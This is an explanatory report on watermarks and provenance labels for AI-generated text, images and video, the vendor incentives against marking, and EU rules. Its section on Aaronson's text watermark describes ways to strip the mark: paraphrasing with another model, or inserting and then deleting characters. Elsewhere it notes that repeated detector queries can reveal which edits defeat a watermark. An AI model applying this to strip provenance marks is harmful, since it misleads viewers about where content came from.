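# AI provenance marks when the vendor in control gains from their removal

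## What provenance marks are, who controls them and who gains when they are missing

A provenance mark is a signal, attached to content or embedded in it, that shows where the content came from. A mark on AI text, images, video or sound indicates that a particular AI system produced or altered the content. Google announced SynthID, its mark for AI images, in August 2023, and OpenAI began attaching signed records to its images in 2024. Since August 2, 2026, European Union law has required companies that serve the European market to mark what their systems generate.

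The vendor is the company that runs an AI system and sells or gives away its output (European law uses the term "provider"). The vendor usually decides whether the output carries a mark, how strong the mark is and who can look for it. Many of its customers would prefer unmarked output.

### One image and its marks

According to OpenAI, supported images made with ChatGPT now carry two marks. One is signed metadata, a record attached to the file that can state which tool made the image and when. Its cryptographic signature becomes invalid if anyone tampers with the record. The format, C2PA, is an open standard named after the industry coalition behind it, and users see the records under the name Content Credentials. The other mark is a watermark, an imperceptible pattern in the pixels that only detector software can find. OpenAI uses Google's SynthID for this. A visible label, such as a logo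 in the corner, appears only if the user asks for one in the prompt.

If a user downloads an image, crops it and posts a screenshot, the metadata is lost because the screenshot is a new file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, resizing and format changes as other ways to lose it. Much of this loss is accidental. A visible label would survive the screenshot but might be cropped out, and software can now erase logos automatically.

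The watermark is more likely to survive editing. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the version of Google's watermark that outside partners can use. The test put 10,000 photographs through 30 common alterations, including crops, colour filters, compression and overlaid text. With the detector set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images, it found 99.98% of marked images on average and 98.06% after the harshest combinations of edits. The averages for seven rival watermarks ranged from 66% to 91%. Google ran this test itself and covered only everyday edits, and deliberate attempts to destroy the watermark are harder to withstand.

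Somebody now sees the post and uploads the picture to OpenAI's verification page. If the page finds the watermark, the picture very probably passed through an OpenAI tool at some point. Intact metadata would also have identified who signed the record and indicated that nobody had changed the file since. Neither the watermark nor the metadata can show that the picture is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that trust in the content still depends on trust in the signer.

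Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that a signature should break when someone alters the content, while an AI watermark should survive the change. That is a good reason to use both. Young and colleagues modelled 60 combinations of methods, of which only 20 gave a high-confidence answer, according to a count by the technology site The Decoder. Those 20 needed either an intact signed record or a watermark that led back to a stored copy of one.

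A vendor can also keep evidence on its own servers, in logs of what it generated or as fingerprints. A fingerprint is a compact numerical summary of an output, which the vendor stores and can later compare with a file. Users can't crop out evidence stored this way. But storage costs money, and false matches increase as the database grows, so Gowal and colleagues expect vendors to keep fingerprints only for a limited time. Young and colleagues would reserve them for manual forensic work. The search also happens only if the vendor is willing to run it.

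Plain text is harder to mark than other media. It has nowhere to put metadata unless it is in a file such as a PDF, so the watermark has to be encoded in the choice of words, and short or factual passages offer few choices.

### A loose word in policy documents

Lawmakers have often called all of this "watermarking". In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 American and European policy documents from 2022 to the start of 2025, 43 of them bills or laws. Five bills used the word without defining it. In a Vermont bill, it meant embedded information that is reasonably difficult to remove and lets a consumer check whether content is synthetic. In a Pennsylvania bill, it meant "a mark placed on" an AI-generated image or video, apparently a visible one, since it had to cover 30% of the content at no less than 50% opacity. The US cybersecurity agency CISA used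 the word for a way to show that your content really comes from you, which is closer to the opposite of marking content as synthetic.

If a rule requires only "a watermark", a vendor that would prefer weak marks can pick whichever meaning of the word burdens it least. From here on, "watermark" means only the imperceptible signal in the content itself. A logo is a visible label, a C2PA record is signed metadata, and "mark" covers all three.

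### Why a missing mark proves little

If OpenAI's verification page finds nothing in the posted picture, OpenAI's tools may still have made it. OpenAI lists several possible reasons. The picture may predate the marks, or come from a product or export route that does not carry them. Someone may have stripped the metadata, and edits may have weakened the watermark. OpenAI therefore draws no conclusion from an empty result. The page also does not cover other vendors' output, and people who run openly released models on their own machines can switch marking off. Fábrega and colleagues know of no watermark for such models that cannot be trivially removed. For text, Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that the company's key helps estimate whether Claude partly wrote a passage, but cannot confirm that a human wrote it.

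Germani and Spitale (2026) warn in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that once marks are common, audiences may start to assume unmarked content is real. How often they would be wrong depends partly on how many AI images keep their marks. Suppose half the images in a feed come from AI, and 60% of those still carry a mark that a detector can find. Two in seven of the unmarked images would then be synthetic. If 90% still carried a detectable mark, the figure would drop to one in eleven.

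As more vendors reliably mark their output, a missing mark becomes better evidence that content is not AI-generated. This also makes unmarked fakes more convincing, so a vendor that leaves its output unmarked sells a product that its rivals' marks have made more valuable.

Susser and colleagues point out that treating every unmarked file as suspect would work only if cameras and ordinary editing tools marked their output too. Until they do, this rule would cast suspicion on genuine photographs as well as fakes.

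### Five control points

Whether the viewer of that picture can learn where it came from depends on five decisions.

1. Whether to embed a mark. This belongs to the vendor, and as Fábrega and colleagues note, the vendor can decide it afresh for each output. At OpenAI, coverage varies with the product, model, export path and file type.

2. At what strength, and with what exceptions. The vendor again, for the most part. A watermark that survives more edits, or carries more information, tends to be easier to see. Gowal and colleagues say frankly that in the race for quality watermarking "can be an afterthought", and they allow for leaving out difficult content such as nearly uniform images. Customers sometimes get a say as well: Anthropic warns that on six older Claude models the text watermark may be unreliable when the settings that govern random word choice are not at their defaults.

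3. Who holds the key, the secret that fixes a watermark's pattern and that a detector normally needs. Usually this is the vendor, or the company that supplies its watermark. There is a sound reason to guard it, since under most current schemes anyone with the key can put the mark on content the vendor never made.

4. Who may run the detector. The vendor decides this too. OpenAI lets anyone upload an image, audio file or PDF, but checks only for signs of its own tools. Anthropic promised a detection service in August 2026 without giving a date. Open access has a cost, because an attacker can query a detector over and over to learn which edits defeat it.

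5. Who preserves the mark downstream. Here the vendor loses its grip. The user decides what to do with the file, and the platform that hosts it decides whether to keep the metadata and whether to show viewers anything.

The vendor has the most control over the first four. It has a legitimate security reason to keep keys and detectors secret, but secrecy also suits a vendor that wants to avoid scrutiny, and outsiders have little way to tell which motive is at work. Fábrega and colleagues raise a related concern that a detector's operator could return wrong answers, and they ask whether anyone would notice.

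### Insiders with a motive

Technical work on watermarks mostly deals with outside attackers. In Gowal and colleagues' threat models, the vendor defends against an attacker who wants to remove the mark, forge it or steal the system behind it. A motivated insider is a party that gains if the mark is absent and that controls embedding, the key, the detector or the file's later distribution. The vendor, its customer and the platform can each be a motivated insider, with different powers.

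The vendor has the widest control over marks, and its use of that control is the hardest for others to see. *Position* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them. A dishonest vendor could use its secret detector to recognise its own model's answers and vote for them. In this case the vendor gains from a mark that only it can read, but the same private control would also let it leave marks out without others noticing.

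The customer controls the file after download. Some customers want to deceive people about where it came from. Others did most of the work themselves and resent a mark that doesn't show it; Liu and colleagues mention non-native speakers who use a model to polish their prose. Germani and Spitale cite research in which audiences valued AI-assisted art less, which gives an illustrator a commercial reason not to disclose using AI. Susser and colleagues expect companies that buy AI services to welcome marks as a measure of how much use they get from the services, but expect the employees to object for fear of surveillance.

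Platforms may destroy metadata as a by-product of processing uploads, but they can also have an interest in whether content is marked. In Susser and colleagues' example, a music streaming service might save on licensing fees if listeners play synthetic songs, at some risk to its reputation later. Meta and TikTok are both vendor and platform, since they offer AI generators inside their own apps.

These parties can strip a mark after it is added or leave it out from the start. Stripping takes some effort or happens by accident, may damage the content, and can fail or leave a second mark behind. Leaving the mark out takes no effort and cannot fail, and better watermarking research does not help prevent it. The verification page shows the same empty result in both cases, so someone has to get fresh output directly from the vendor and test it to tell which happened.

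The bills that Fábrega and colleagues read were poorly equipped to deal with marks being left out. Seven would have banned anyone from removing marks. Fourteen required some form of imperceptible disclosure, but only two of those mentioned detection, so the other twelve, read literally, would have accepted a watermark that nobody can detect.

### What the vendor stands to gain

*LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) observes that the party that pays to embed a mark may not be the party that benefits from checking it. The beneficiaries are teachers, editors and people scrolling through a feed. The vendor pays for the engineering and may lose customers, because a user who dislikes the mark can move to a competitor without one or run an open model at home. Leaving output unmarked therefore protects the vendor's subscription income, and it suits professionals who pass the work on under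 their own names.

Liu and colleagues regard this misalignment as the most fundamental obstacle to watermarking AI text, ahead of any technical weakness. In their position paper, they argue from the structure of the market and do not measure how many users switch. Still, the record up to 2025 is consistent with their argument, since Google's was the only deployed text watermark they could name.

They also argued that regulation alone would not bring wide adoption. Events in 2026 partly contradict this. Anthropic says it watermarks Claude's text to comply with the EU AI Act, and about 190 organisations have signed the accompanying code of practice. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it was extending its marks to text in the EU, for the same reason. A law that binds every large vendor also weakens the threat that users will switch vendors, and Anthropic makes a point of telling users in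 its announcement that other major developers will add watermarks too.

Besides compliance, a vendor that marks its output can gain a reputation for responsibility and sell marking as a service. OpenAI, for example, presents its built-in marks as something business customers can carry forward to meet their own legal duties at no extra cost. A vendor can also use a watermark privately to filter its own output out of its training data, since models trained on too much AI-generated text tend to get worse, a problem known as model collapse. If someone trains a rival model on the vendor's text without permission, the watermark's pattern can persist in that model, which helps to prove the copying.

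For filtering, though, the vendor needs only a private key and a private detector, and Liu and colleagues note that the watermark does not have to be very robust. The vendor could get the full benefit of filtering even if no one outside the company could check a file, so it can have a reason to embed a mark without having a reason to let others detect it. Of the gains from marking, only reputation and the sale of compliance to business customers plausibly depend on a detector that outsiders can use.

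## OpenAI's unreleased watermark for ChatGPT text

In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT's text and a detector for it, but had released neither. According to the opening of the article, which the site OODA Loop reposted, staff had debated the project for about two years, and the tool had been ready for about a year. A person familiar with the project told the paper, "It's just a matter of pressing a button."

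According to OpenAI's internal documents, the tool is 99.9% effective. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* notes that this applies only when ChatGPT has written enough new text, a condition that some other coverage omitted. "Effective" could mean that the detector finds 99.9% of marked passages, or that a positive result is 99.9% certain to be right. Without a passage length and a false-positive rate, a teacher could not tell from this figure how well the tool would work on a one-page essay.

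### How Aaronson's scheme works

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, took leave in 2022 to work at OpenAI, where his main project was text watermarking. In a talk that November, published as *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson said he hoped future GPT models would include the watermark, and that the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built a working prototype. The exact configuration of OpenAI's tool is not public, so the steps below describe Aaronson's idea and may differ from the tool in detail.

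A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each position it calculates a probability for every candidate, and the server then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme keeps the probabilities and replaces only the random draw. Aaronson explained the selection rule in an interview with Filan (2023). With "word" standing for "token", it goes like this:

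1. The server feeds a secret key and the few preceding words into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the key. The function gives each candidate word a number r between 0 and 1.
2. For each candidate the server calculates r^(1/p), where p is the word's probability, and writes the word with the largest result.
3. Later, a detector that has the key goes through the finished text and recalculates r for each word that appears there.
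4. The detector adds up −ln(1 − r) over all these words. In unmarked text the average is 1 per word, so a total well above the number of words points to the watermark.

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was", and the model gives "hot" a probability of 0.7 and "warm" 0.3. The key gives "hot" an r of 0.60 and "warm" an r of 0.90. Then "hot" gets 0.60^(1/0.7), about 0.48, and "warm" gets 0.90^(1/0.3), about 0.70. The server writes "warm", although the model rated "hot" as more likely. For that word, the detector adds −ln(0.10), or about 2.3, to the score. If a person had written "hot" there, the detector would have added about 0.9.

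The exponent penalises unlikely words just enough to keep each word's original probability of being chosen. Picking the largest r^(1/p) is the same as picking the smallest −ln(r)/p, which behaves like the waiting time for an event that happens at rate p. Since the probabilities add up to 1, each word comes first with probability p. Over many different contexts, "hot" is therefore chosen 70% of the time, as it would be without the watermark. This is why Aaronson could say, in *Theory and AI Alignment*, that the scheme does not degrade output quality at all.

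The signal builds up over many words. If every word were a 70/30 choice like this one, marked text would average about 1.45 per word. Twenty marked words would score about 29, and roughly one in thirty unmarked passages of that length would score as high by luck. Two hundred marked words would score about 290, which fewer than one in a million unmarked passages of that length would reach. Real text carries less signal per word because the model is nearly certain of many words, and a word that is the only possible choice carries none. Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough in practice.

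The detector needs only the text and the key, not the prompt or the model. Each r depends on just a few preceding words, so changing one word spoils only the numbers close to it. Rewriting the whole passage with another model spoils nearly all of them, as Aaronson conceded in the 2022 lecture. OpenAI itself described an easier method, in which a user asks ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deletes the characters. The server chose each word when those characters were part of the preceding text, so once they are gone, the detector calculates different numbers and the score falls back towards 1 per word.

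### Two surveys, one month

In April 2023, OpenAI commissioned a survey in which people around the world supported an AI detection tool by four to one. That month it also surveyed ChatGPT users, of whom 69% thought the technology would lead to false accusations and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less.

Willison (2024), in *There's a Tool to Catch Students Cheating With ChatGPT*, quotes the Journal's full sentence on that last answer, which says these users would use ChatGPT less "if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't". Because the question assumed an unmarked rival, the result can't show what would happen if every large vendor marked its text. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content* reported the result as 30% who would probably switch to a competitor, which is a stronger claim because people can use a product less without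 leaving it. People also often don't do what they tell a survey they will.

The two surveys are consistent because most people who want to check a text did not write it with ChatGPT themselves.

### Why neither vendor wants to mark alone

The second survey can be modeled as a simple game between two vendors, A and B, that each start with 100 units of use. Suppose the 30% who object when only one vendor marks its text would halve their use of that vendor, so it loses 15 units to its rival. Marking also lowers a vendor's result by 2 units, through engineering work and annoyance, whatever the rival does. Only the 30% comes from the survey; the other figures are illustrative. Each cell gives A's result first.

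| | B does not mark | B marks |
|---|---|---|
| A does not mark | 100, 100 | 115, 83 |
| A marks | 83, 115 | 98, 98 |

If B leaves its text unmarked, A gets 100 by not marking and 83 by marking. If B marks, A gets 115 by not marking and 98 by marking. Either way, A is 17 units better off without the watermark, and so is B. Neither will start marking, even if the public favors watermarks four to one.

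A rule that binds both vendors leaves only the bottom right cell. Each vendor now loses 2 units by marking instead of 17, since the customer who dislikes watermarks has no unmarked rival to go to. A company that would never have marked its text voluntarily might therefore put up little resistance to a law requiring it. Willison argued in 2024 that marking was "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage", because a determined cheat could simply pick a model without a watermark. A common rule reduces both problems, since both come from the unmarked rival.

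But even under the rule, A can gain 17 units by secretly leaving the watermark out while B complies. A fine of 100 units would deter A only if its chance of getting caught were above 17%, and that chance depends on whether outsiders can test A's text for the watermark.

Google's behaviour fits this game badly. It watermarked Gemini's text before any law required it to, using a method that Aaronson calls extremely similar to the one OpenAI shelved. The most likely explanation is that Google restricts its detector. People have to apply to use it, and Aaronson says Google has been stingy with access, so a student who writes an essay with Gemini runs little risk of getting caught. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the users who disliked OpenAI's plan objected mainly because it could expose cheating and plagiarism. If so, much of the 15-unit loss comes from letting teachers use the detector,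 and a vendor can avoid that part by watermarking the text and keeping the detector to itself.

### Did OpenAI's stated reasons decide the matter?

In 2024, OpenAI publicly cited risks as its reason for not releasing the watermark. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the method was "technically promising" but that the company was taking a "deliberate approach", as Ha (2024) reported in *OpenAI says it’s taking a ‘deliberate approach’ to releasing tools*. Tom's Guide's *Watch out, students! OpenAI is about to make it impossible for you* quotes the two main weaknesses OpenAI named. Users could remove the watermark by translating the text or rewording it with another model, and the watermark could stigmatise non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT as a writing aid. False accusations were a further concern.

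The fact that rewording can remove the watermark is the weakest explanation for why OpenAI didn't release it. Aaronson knew about this problem in 2022 and still wanted to release the watermark. By 2024, OpenAI was already attaching metadata to its images, even though metadata is also easy to lose.

False accusations are a more serious worry, and OpenAI had already faced this problem. In January 2023 it released a tool to help teachers spot AI writing, which O'Brien and Gecker (2023) covered in *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat*. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI withdrew the tool after seven months because it missed too much AI text and flagged too much human writing. The tool had no watermark to detect, so it had to guess from the writing itself. With a watermark, the operator can reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score, but more marked text will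 then be missed.

A higher threshold doesn't help the non-native speaker, though. If someone writes an essay and has ChatGPT polish the English, the detector may correctly find the watermark, and a teacher may then wrongly conclude that ChatGPT did the work. This is a good argument against giving the detector to every school, but a much weaker one against embedding the watermark, since OpenAI could have marked the text and restricted the detector. A restricted detector might not stay restricted, and essays marked today could expose their writers years later. That is a fair reason to hesitate, but it isn't among the reasons OpenAI gave.

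The Journal described employees torn between the company's commitment to transparency and their wish to attract and keep users. Aaronson, who was at OpenAI at the time, writes that the company never deployed the method because it worried, "among other things", that customers would hate the idea and leave for a competitor.

By October 2026 text watermarks were still easy to remove, detectors still made mistakes and non-native speakers still used ChatGPT to polish their prose, yet OpenAI released a text watermark, citing European law. The risks it had stated were therefore not prohibitive. They may still have been sincere, since a cautious company would also accept under legal duty what it would not do by choice. The fear of losing users was probably the main reason OpenAI kept the watermark out of ChatGPT, while the fear of false accusations better explains why the detector is still closed.

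### What OpenAI has shipped since August 2026

OpenAI had no text watermark in ChatGPT when the EU's marking duty took effect on August 2. Two days earlier, it had said in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) that it was working to cover text "as standards and tooling continue to mature". In early September, its customer guidance, *EU AI Act*, still listed watermarks only for images and audio. By then, Anthropic had announced text watermarks for new Claude models, which it was applying worldwide, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) reported that many people were upset, even though Google already seemed to be doing something similar with Gemini.

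OpenAI followed on October 5 with *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, eight weeks before the EU's deadline for older models. Its watermark is called textGrain and, like Aaronson's scheme, puts a statistical signal into the choice of words. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, sets out the terms:

- In the EU, eligible text from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would get the watermark over the following weeks, on all plans.
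- Outside the EU, OpenAI does not mark ChatGPT text by default. It says that the regional start gives it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback".
- Businesses that reach OpenAI's models through its programming interface, the API, can switch the watermark on for select models anywhere in the world. It stays off unless they do.
- Only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector, and OpenAI decides on applications case by case.

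Under the API default, the customer decides whether to embed a mark, which is the first control point. A company that sells ghostwritten blog posts can keep them unmarked by leaving the setting unchanged.

In OpenAI's tests, a detector set to flag about 1% of unmarked text found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones (roughly 300 words). It did substantially worse on mathematics, which allows less freedom in word choice. These rates are lower than the old 99.9%, but the new watermark isn't necessarily weaker, since the text length and error rate behind the old figure are unknown. The 1% false-positive rate does add to the worry about false accusations, because a university that checked 1,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about ten of them.

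OpenAI says it keeps the detector off the public web because it can miss watermarks and produce false positives, though its checker for images and audio is open to everyone. It also plans to release the textGrain technology as open source. That could help outsiders study the method, but they would still need OpenAI's key to check ChatGPT's text. In December 2026, Aaronson told EUobserver that he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

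## Visible labels that paying customers could remove: Veo, Sora and Gemini

OpenAI withheld its text watermark from everyone. For video, OpenAI and Google put a visible label on most customers' output but let their highest-paying customers get videos without it. Both companies call this label a "visible watermark" in their statements below.

### Google turns a paid exception into a setting

In May 2025 Google was rolling out Veo 3, which makes short video clips with sound. At first the clips carried only SynthID, according to Business Today's *Google Veo 3 coming to India soon* (2025). On May 30, Google's *We're bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (2025) announced a visible label for all videos "except for videos generated by Ultra members in Flow". Flow is Google's filmmaking tool, and Ultra was Google's top subscription, at $249.99 a month. Subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan got the label,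 according to Google's *Flow Help Centre*. The label sat in the lower right corner, and Business Today called it "very subtle and easy to miss".

The Ultra videos still contained the SynthID watermark, but Google had opened its detector only the week before, and only to early testers. Most people who came across an Ultra video that summer saw no label and could not check for the watermark.

In November 2025 Google made the same exception for images from its new generator, Nano Banana Pro. Images from free and Pro accounts kept a small sparkle, the Gemini logo. Google removed it from Ultra images because, according to its announcement, professional work needs "a clean visual canvas" (reproduced in Tech Buzz Ireland's *Google Introduces Nano Banana Pro*). The same day, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced that Nano Banana Pro images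 made in the Gemini app would carry C2PA metadata, and that anyone could now ask the app whether an image contained the SynthID watermark. Viewers of Ultra images could therefore check for the watermark from the day the label was removed, but viewers of Ultra videos had no such check when those videos lost their label.

In March 2026, Ultra subscribers complained on Google's support forums that the label had started to appear on their videos too, which they regarded as a fault in the product. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that a forum adviser, not Google itself, said the system had been treating some Ultra accounts as Pro since an update. The adviser also suggested that the EU AI Act might be forcing labels on users in the EU and the UK. That is doubtful, because the Act's marking duty began only in August and the UK is not in the EU.

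On August 14, 2026, Google made the label optional for Gemini users generally. A setting called Media Watermark hides it on images, videos and music. Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who runs the Gemini app, called the change a "papercut fixed", according to TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026). SynthID and C2PA metadata stay in the file either way.

Google does not offer the setting in countries where the law requires a visible label. It had not listed those countries for Gemini when Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini* covered the launch, but its help page for Flow named India, South Korea and Vietnam. TechRadar also lists China. Thairath Online cites reports that Ultra subscribers in India, South Korea and Vietnam can still hide the label, which conflicts with the other accounts.

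Google didn't make every label optional. On its help page for Ultra subscribers, it still promises a visible label, "for transparency", on every video that Google Photos makes from a snapshot, whatever the customer pays.

### Sora's label

OpenAI sold a similar exception almost six months before Google did. When it released its video generator Sora in December 2024, OpenAI promised in *Sora is here* (2024) to add visible labels "by default", include C2PA metadata in every video, and use an internal search tool to trace videos. But the plan list in BGR's *OpenAI Finally Releases AI Video Generator Sora To The Public* includes "download without watermark" under ChatGPT Pro, at $200 a month, though not under the $20 Plus plan.

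In the next version of Sora, the label moved around the frame, which made it harder to crop out. On September 30, 2025, OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) stated that "at launch, all outputs carry a visible watermark." By October 11, Pro subscribers were reporting that videos they made from text prompts, including older ones, no longer had the label. Roboin Blog's *OpenAI removes watermarks from Sora-generated videos* (2025) found no announcement of the change from OpenAI. Plus subscribers' videos still had the label, as did videos that started from an uploaded image.

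Clips made through the Sora 2 API seem never to have had a visible label. The API opened on October 6, according to TechInformed (2026), and customers who tried it saw no label on their clips. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) promised the moving label only on downloads from OpenAI's own products, sora.com and the Sora app, so the unlabelled API clips didn't break that promise. A company could therefore build its own video service on Sora 2 and give its customers unlabelled clips.

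OpenAI had also said that all Sora videos carried C2PA metadata. One user tested this and described the results in *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*. The official checking tools found no metadata in videos downloaded with the visible label, but they did find it in a Pro download without the label. If that was typical, OpenAI was applying one mark or the other while telling the public that every video had both. Anyone who cropped or erased the label from a Plus video would then have had a file with no mark that outsiders could read. The test covered only a few downloads from the website on a Windows computer, so it can't show how common the gap was. But it did contradict OpenAI's public statement, and the user needed only free software to run it.

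By March 23, 2026, OpenAI had weakened its promise of a visible label on "all" outputs to "many outputs" (*Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). It guaranteed the label only on shared videos made from photos of real people.

News that OpenAI would close Sora came the next day. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the closure to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on other products, and nothing suggests that labels played a part. The app and website closed on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24 as the last day for the API, so Sora is no longer on sale. OpenAI also plans to permanently delete users' Sora data, but it doesn't say whether its internal search tools will keep enough information to recognise old Sora videos, which are still in circulation.

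### What viewers could still find out

The table shows the other marks that each vendor said its unlabelled output carried.

| Output without a visible label | Other marks, according to the vendor | Who could read them |
|---|---|---|
| Veo video from Flow, Ultra plan, May 2025 | SynthID | Google and its early testers |
| Gemini image, Ultra plan, November 2025 | SynthID, C2PA metadata | SynthID: anyone using the Gemini app. Metadata: anyone with an intact file |
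| Gemini or Flow output with the label switched off, August 2026 | SynthID, C2PA metadata | Anyone signed in to Gemini, up to a daily limit |
| Sora 2 download, Pro plan, October 2025 | C2PA metadata, internal search records | Metadata: anyone with an intact file. Search records: only OpenAI |
| Sora 2 clip from the API, October 2025 | Unclear, as OpenAI's statements differ on whether the metadata promise covered the API | Metadata, if present: anyone with an intact file |

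Vendors argue that professionals need clean files and that the remaining marks reveal where a file came from. The first claim is true. In the OpenAI forum thread *How to remove Sora 2 watermark?*, customers complained that the label made clips unusable for work, and one threatened to cancel a Pro subscription over it. In *Regression*, a Gemini user described turning a labelled image into a video, only for Flow to treat the sparkle as an object in the scene and animate or distort it.

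Woodward assured users that Gemini and Search could still identify AI images through the remaining marks, Search Engine Journal reported. To check an image in Gemini, a viewer has to save the file, sign in, upload it and ask. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* lists a limit of about ten image checks and ten video checks a day, and each video must be shorter than 90 seconds. Someone who watches 200 short clips in a day could check about 5% of them. They would also have to guess which clips to check and would be least likely to suspect a convincing fake, whereas a visible label reaches people even if they suspect nothing.

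The viewer also needs to know which company's tool to use. In May 2026, Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* (2026) announced that OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs were adopting SynthID. According to the help page, however, Gemini can recognise the watermark only in content from Google's own tools. The same page says that if Gemini finds no SynthID, Google's AI did not make or edit the image. That claim is too strong, because the page also says that the watermark may become undetectable after many alterations. A viewer who trusted the claim could wrongly clear a heavily edited fake.

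Viewers of unlabelled Sora videos were worse off. OpenAI's launch documents for Sora 2 mention metadata but no imperceptible watermark. Once uploading a clip had stripped its metadata, only OpenAI's own staff could trace it.

Viewers also lose less when a label is removed if the label conveyed little, as Sora's may have. The customer who started the OpenAI forum thread asked some people what the label meant, and they either didn't know or thought it was a video editor's logo. The poll was informal and the customer wanted the label gone, but the result is believable because only people who have heard of Sora would know that the name indicates an AI-generated video.

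People could also remove the labels without the vendor's help. PetaPixel's *OpenAI’s Sora AI Video Generator Arrives* (2024) pointed out that anybody could crop out Sora's first label, and tools for erasing the second soon appeared. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images* describes Google's setting as an acknowledgement of what users were already doing. This is partly right, since a determined deceiver gains little from the setting. But cropping takes effort with every file and cuts off part of the picture, so many people who didn't want to deceive anyone would have left the label on. With the setting, they choose once, and everything they make afterwards has no visible label. If one of those pictures later spreads without its caption, it also lacks the only mark viewers would have noticed.

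### A label that advertises and a label that informs

A logo on an AI-generated video advertises the vendor's tool to every viewer. If the logo also annoys the person who made the video, it gives them a reason to buy a more expensive plan. In another OpenAI forum thread, *SORA : Why Watermarks Devalue AI Products and Should Be Removed*, a customer wrote that the label makes people feel they have paid for a "crippled" product.

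A label that works well as an advertisement and an upgrade prompt can be bad at informing viewers. An advertisement mainly needs the brand name, whereas viewers need plain words such as "AI-generated", preferably the same words from every vendor. An upgrade prompt also has to disappear when the customer pays, although paying doesn't make the video less misleading. If the aim were to inform, the exceptions would depend on the content. Tom's Guide suggests that labels are useful on realistic scenes that people see without context, and much less useful on obvious illustrations. OpenAI's rule for videos made from photos of real people followed this logic, but the Pro and Ultra exceptions did not.

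The first version of Sora let Pro subscribers download videos without the visible label, and these were the videos most likely to fool someone. Pro subscribers could make 20-second clips at 1080p, while Plus subscribers got labelled clips of up to five seconds at 720p.

A better defence of paid exceptions is that the vendor knows who its paying customers are. One participant in the first forum thread thought this was why API clips had no label, since developers had to verify their identity and agree to terms on misuse. An identity check could help an investigator after a fake has done harm, but it doesn't help the person watching the fake. Google gave a different reason for its exception, which was about how the images look.

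### What the price shows

It makes sense to sell "Download without watermark" as a feature only if some customers will pay for it. In TechRadar's *Sora AI video generation is here and it’s so good*, the reviewer had thought ChatGPT Pro was bad value at $200 a month until Sora arrived. Watermark-free downloads were a large part of the reason the reviewer reconsidered: "Without it you simply can’t use your Sora-created video professionally."

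The $180 monthly gap between Plus and Pro covered more than clean files, because Pro also came with ten times the usage, longer clips and higher resolution. Suppose a small studio valued those extras at $120 a month. It would have upgraded only if clean downloads were worth at least another $60 to it. OpenAI didn't sell clean downloads separately, so their value to customers is unknown, though it surely varied a lot. Some customers would clearly have paid something for them, and a vendor that labelled everyone's videos would have given up that income.

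A vendor that sells the exception has a reason to keep labelling everyone else's output, since nobody would pay to remove a label that wasn't there. That reason weakens when competitors offer unlabelled output for less. In June 2026 ClipJury (2026), a comparison site, listed plans without a visible label at about $10 a month from the video generator Kling and $12 from Runway, against roughly $100 for the cheapest version of Google's Ultra plan. ChatGPT's images had no visible label. Two months later Google stopped charging for label-free output. The only exception it stated was for countries where the law requires the label. Google didn't cite competition as a reason, but the change fits the two-vendor game described earlier, in which neither vendor wants to be the only one whose output carries a mark.

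## What European, Californian and Chinese law asks of vendors

Google introduced its setting for hiding the visible label on August 14, 2026, twelve days after the European Union's marking duty took effect. The exceptions that Google and the press named were all in Asia. European law allowed the setting because the EU AI Act requires vendors to add machine-readable marks and leaves visible labels mostly to their customers.

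Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires vendors whose systems generate audio, images, video or text to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marks and detectors must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as technically feasible, and vendors may take costs into account. The duty covers both free and paid products and binds American vendors that serve Europe.

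Two longer documents explain what this means in practice. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out the steps a vendor promises to take if it chooses to sign. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026) explain how the Commission interprets the Act, but courts don't have to accept that interpretation.

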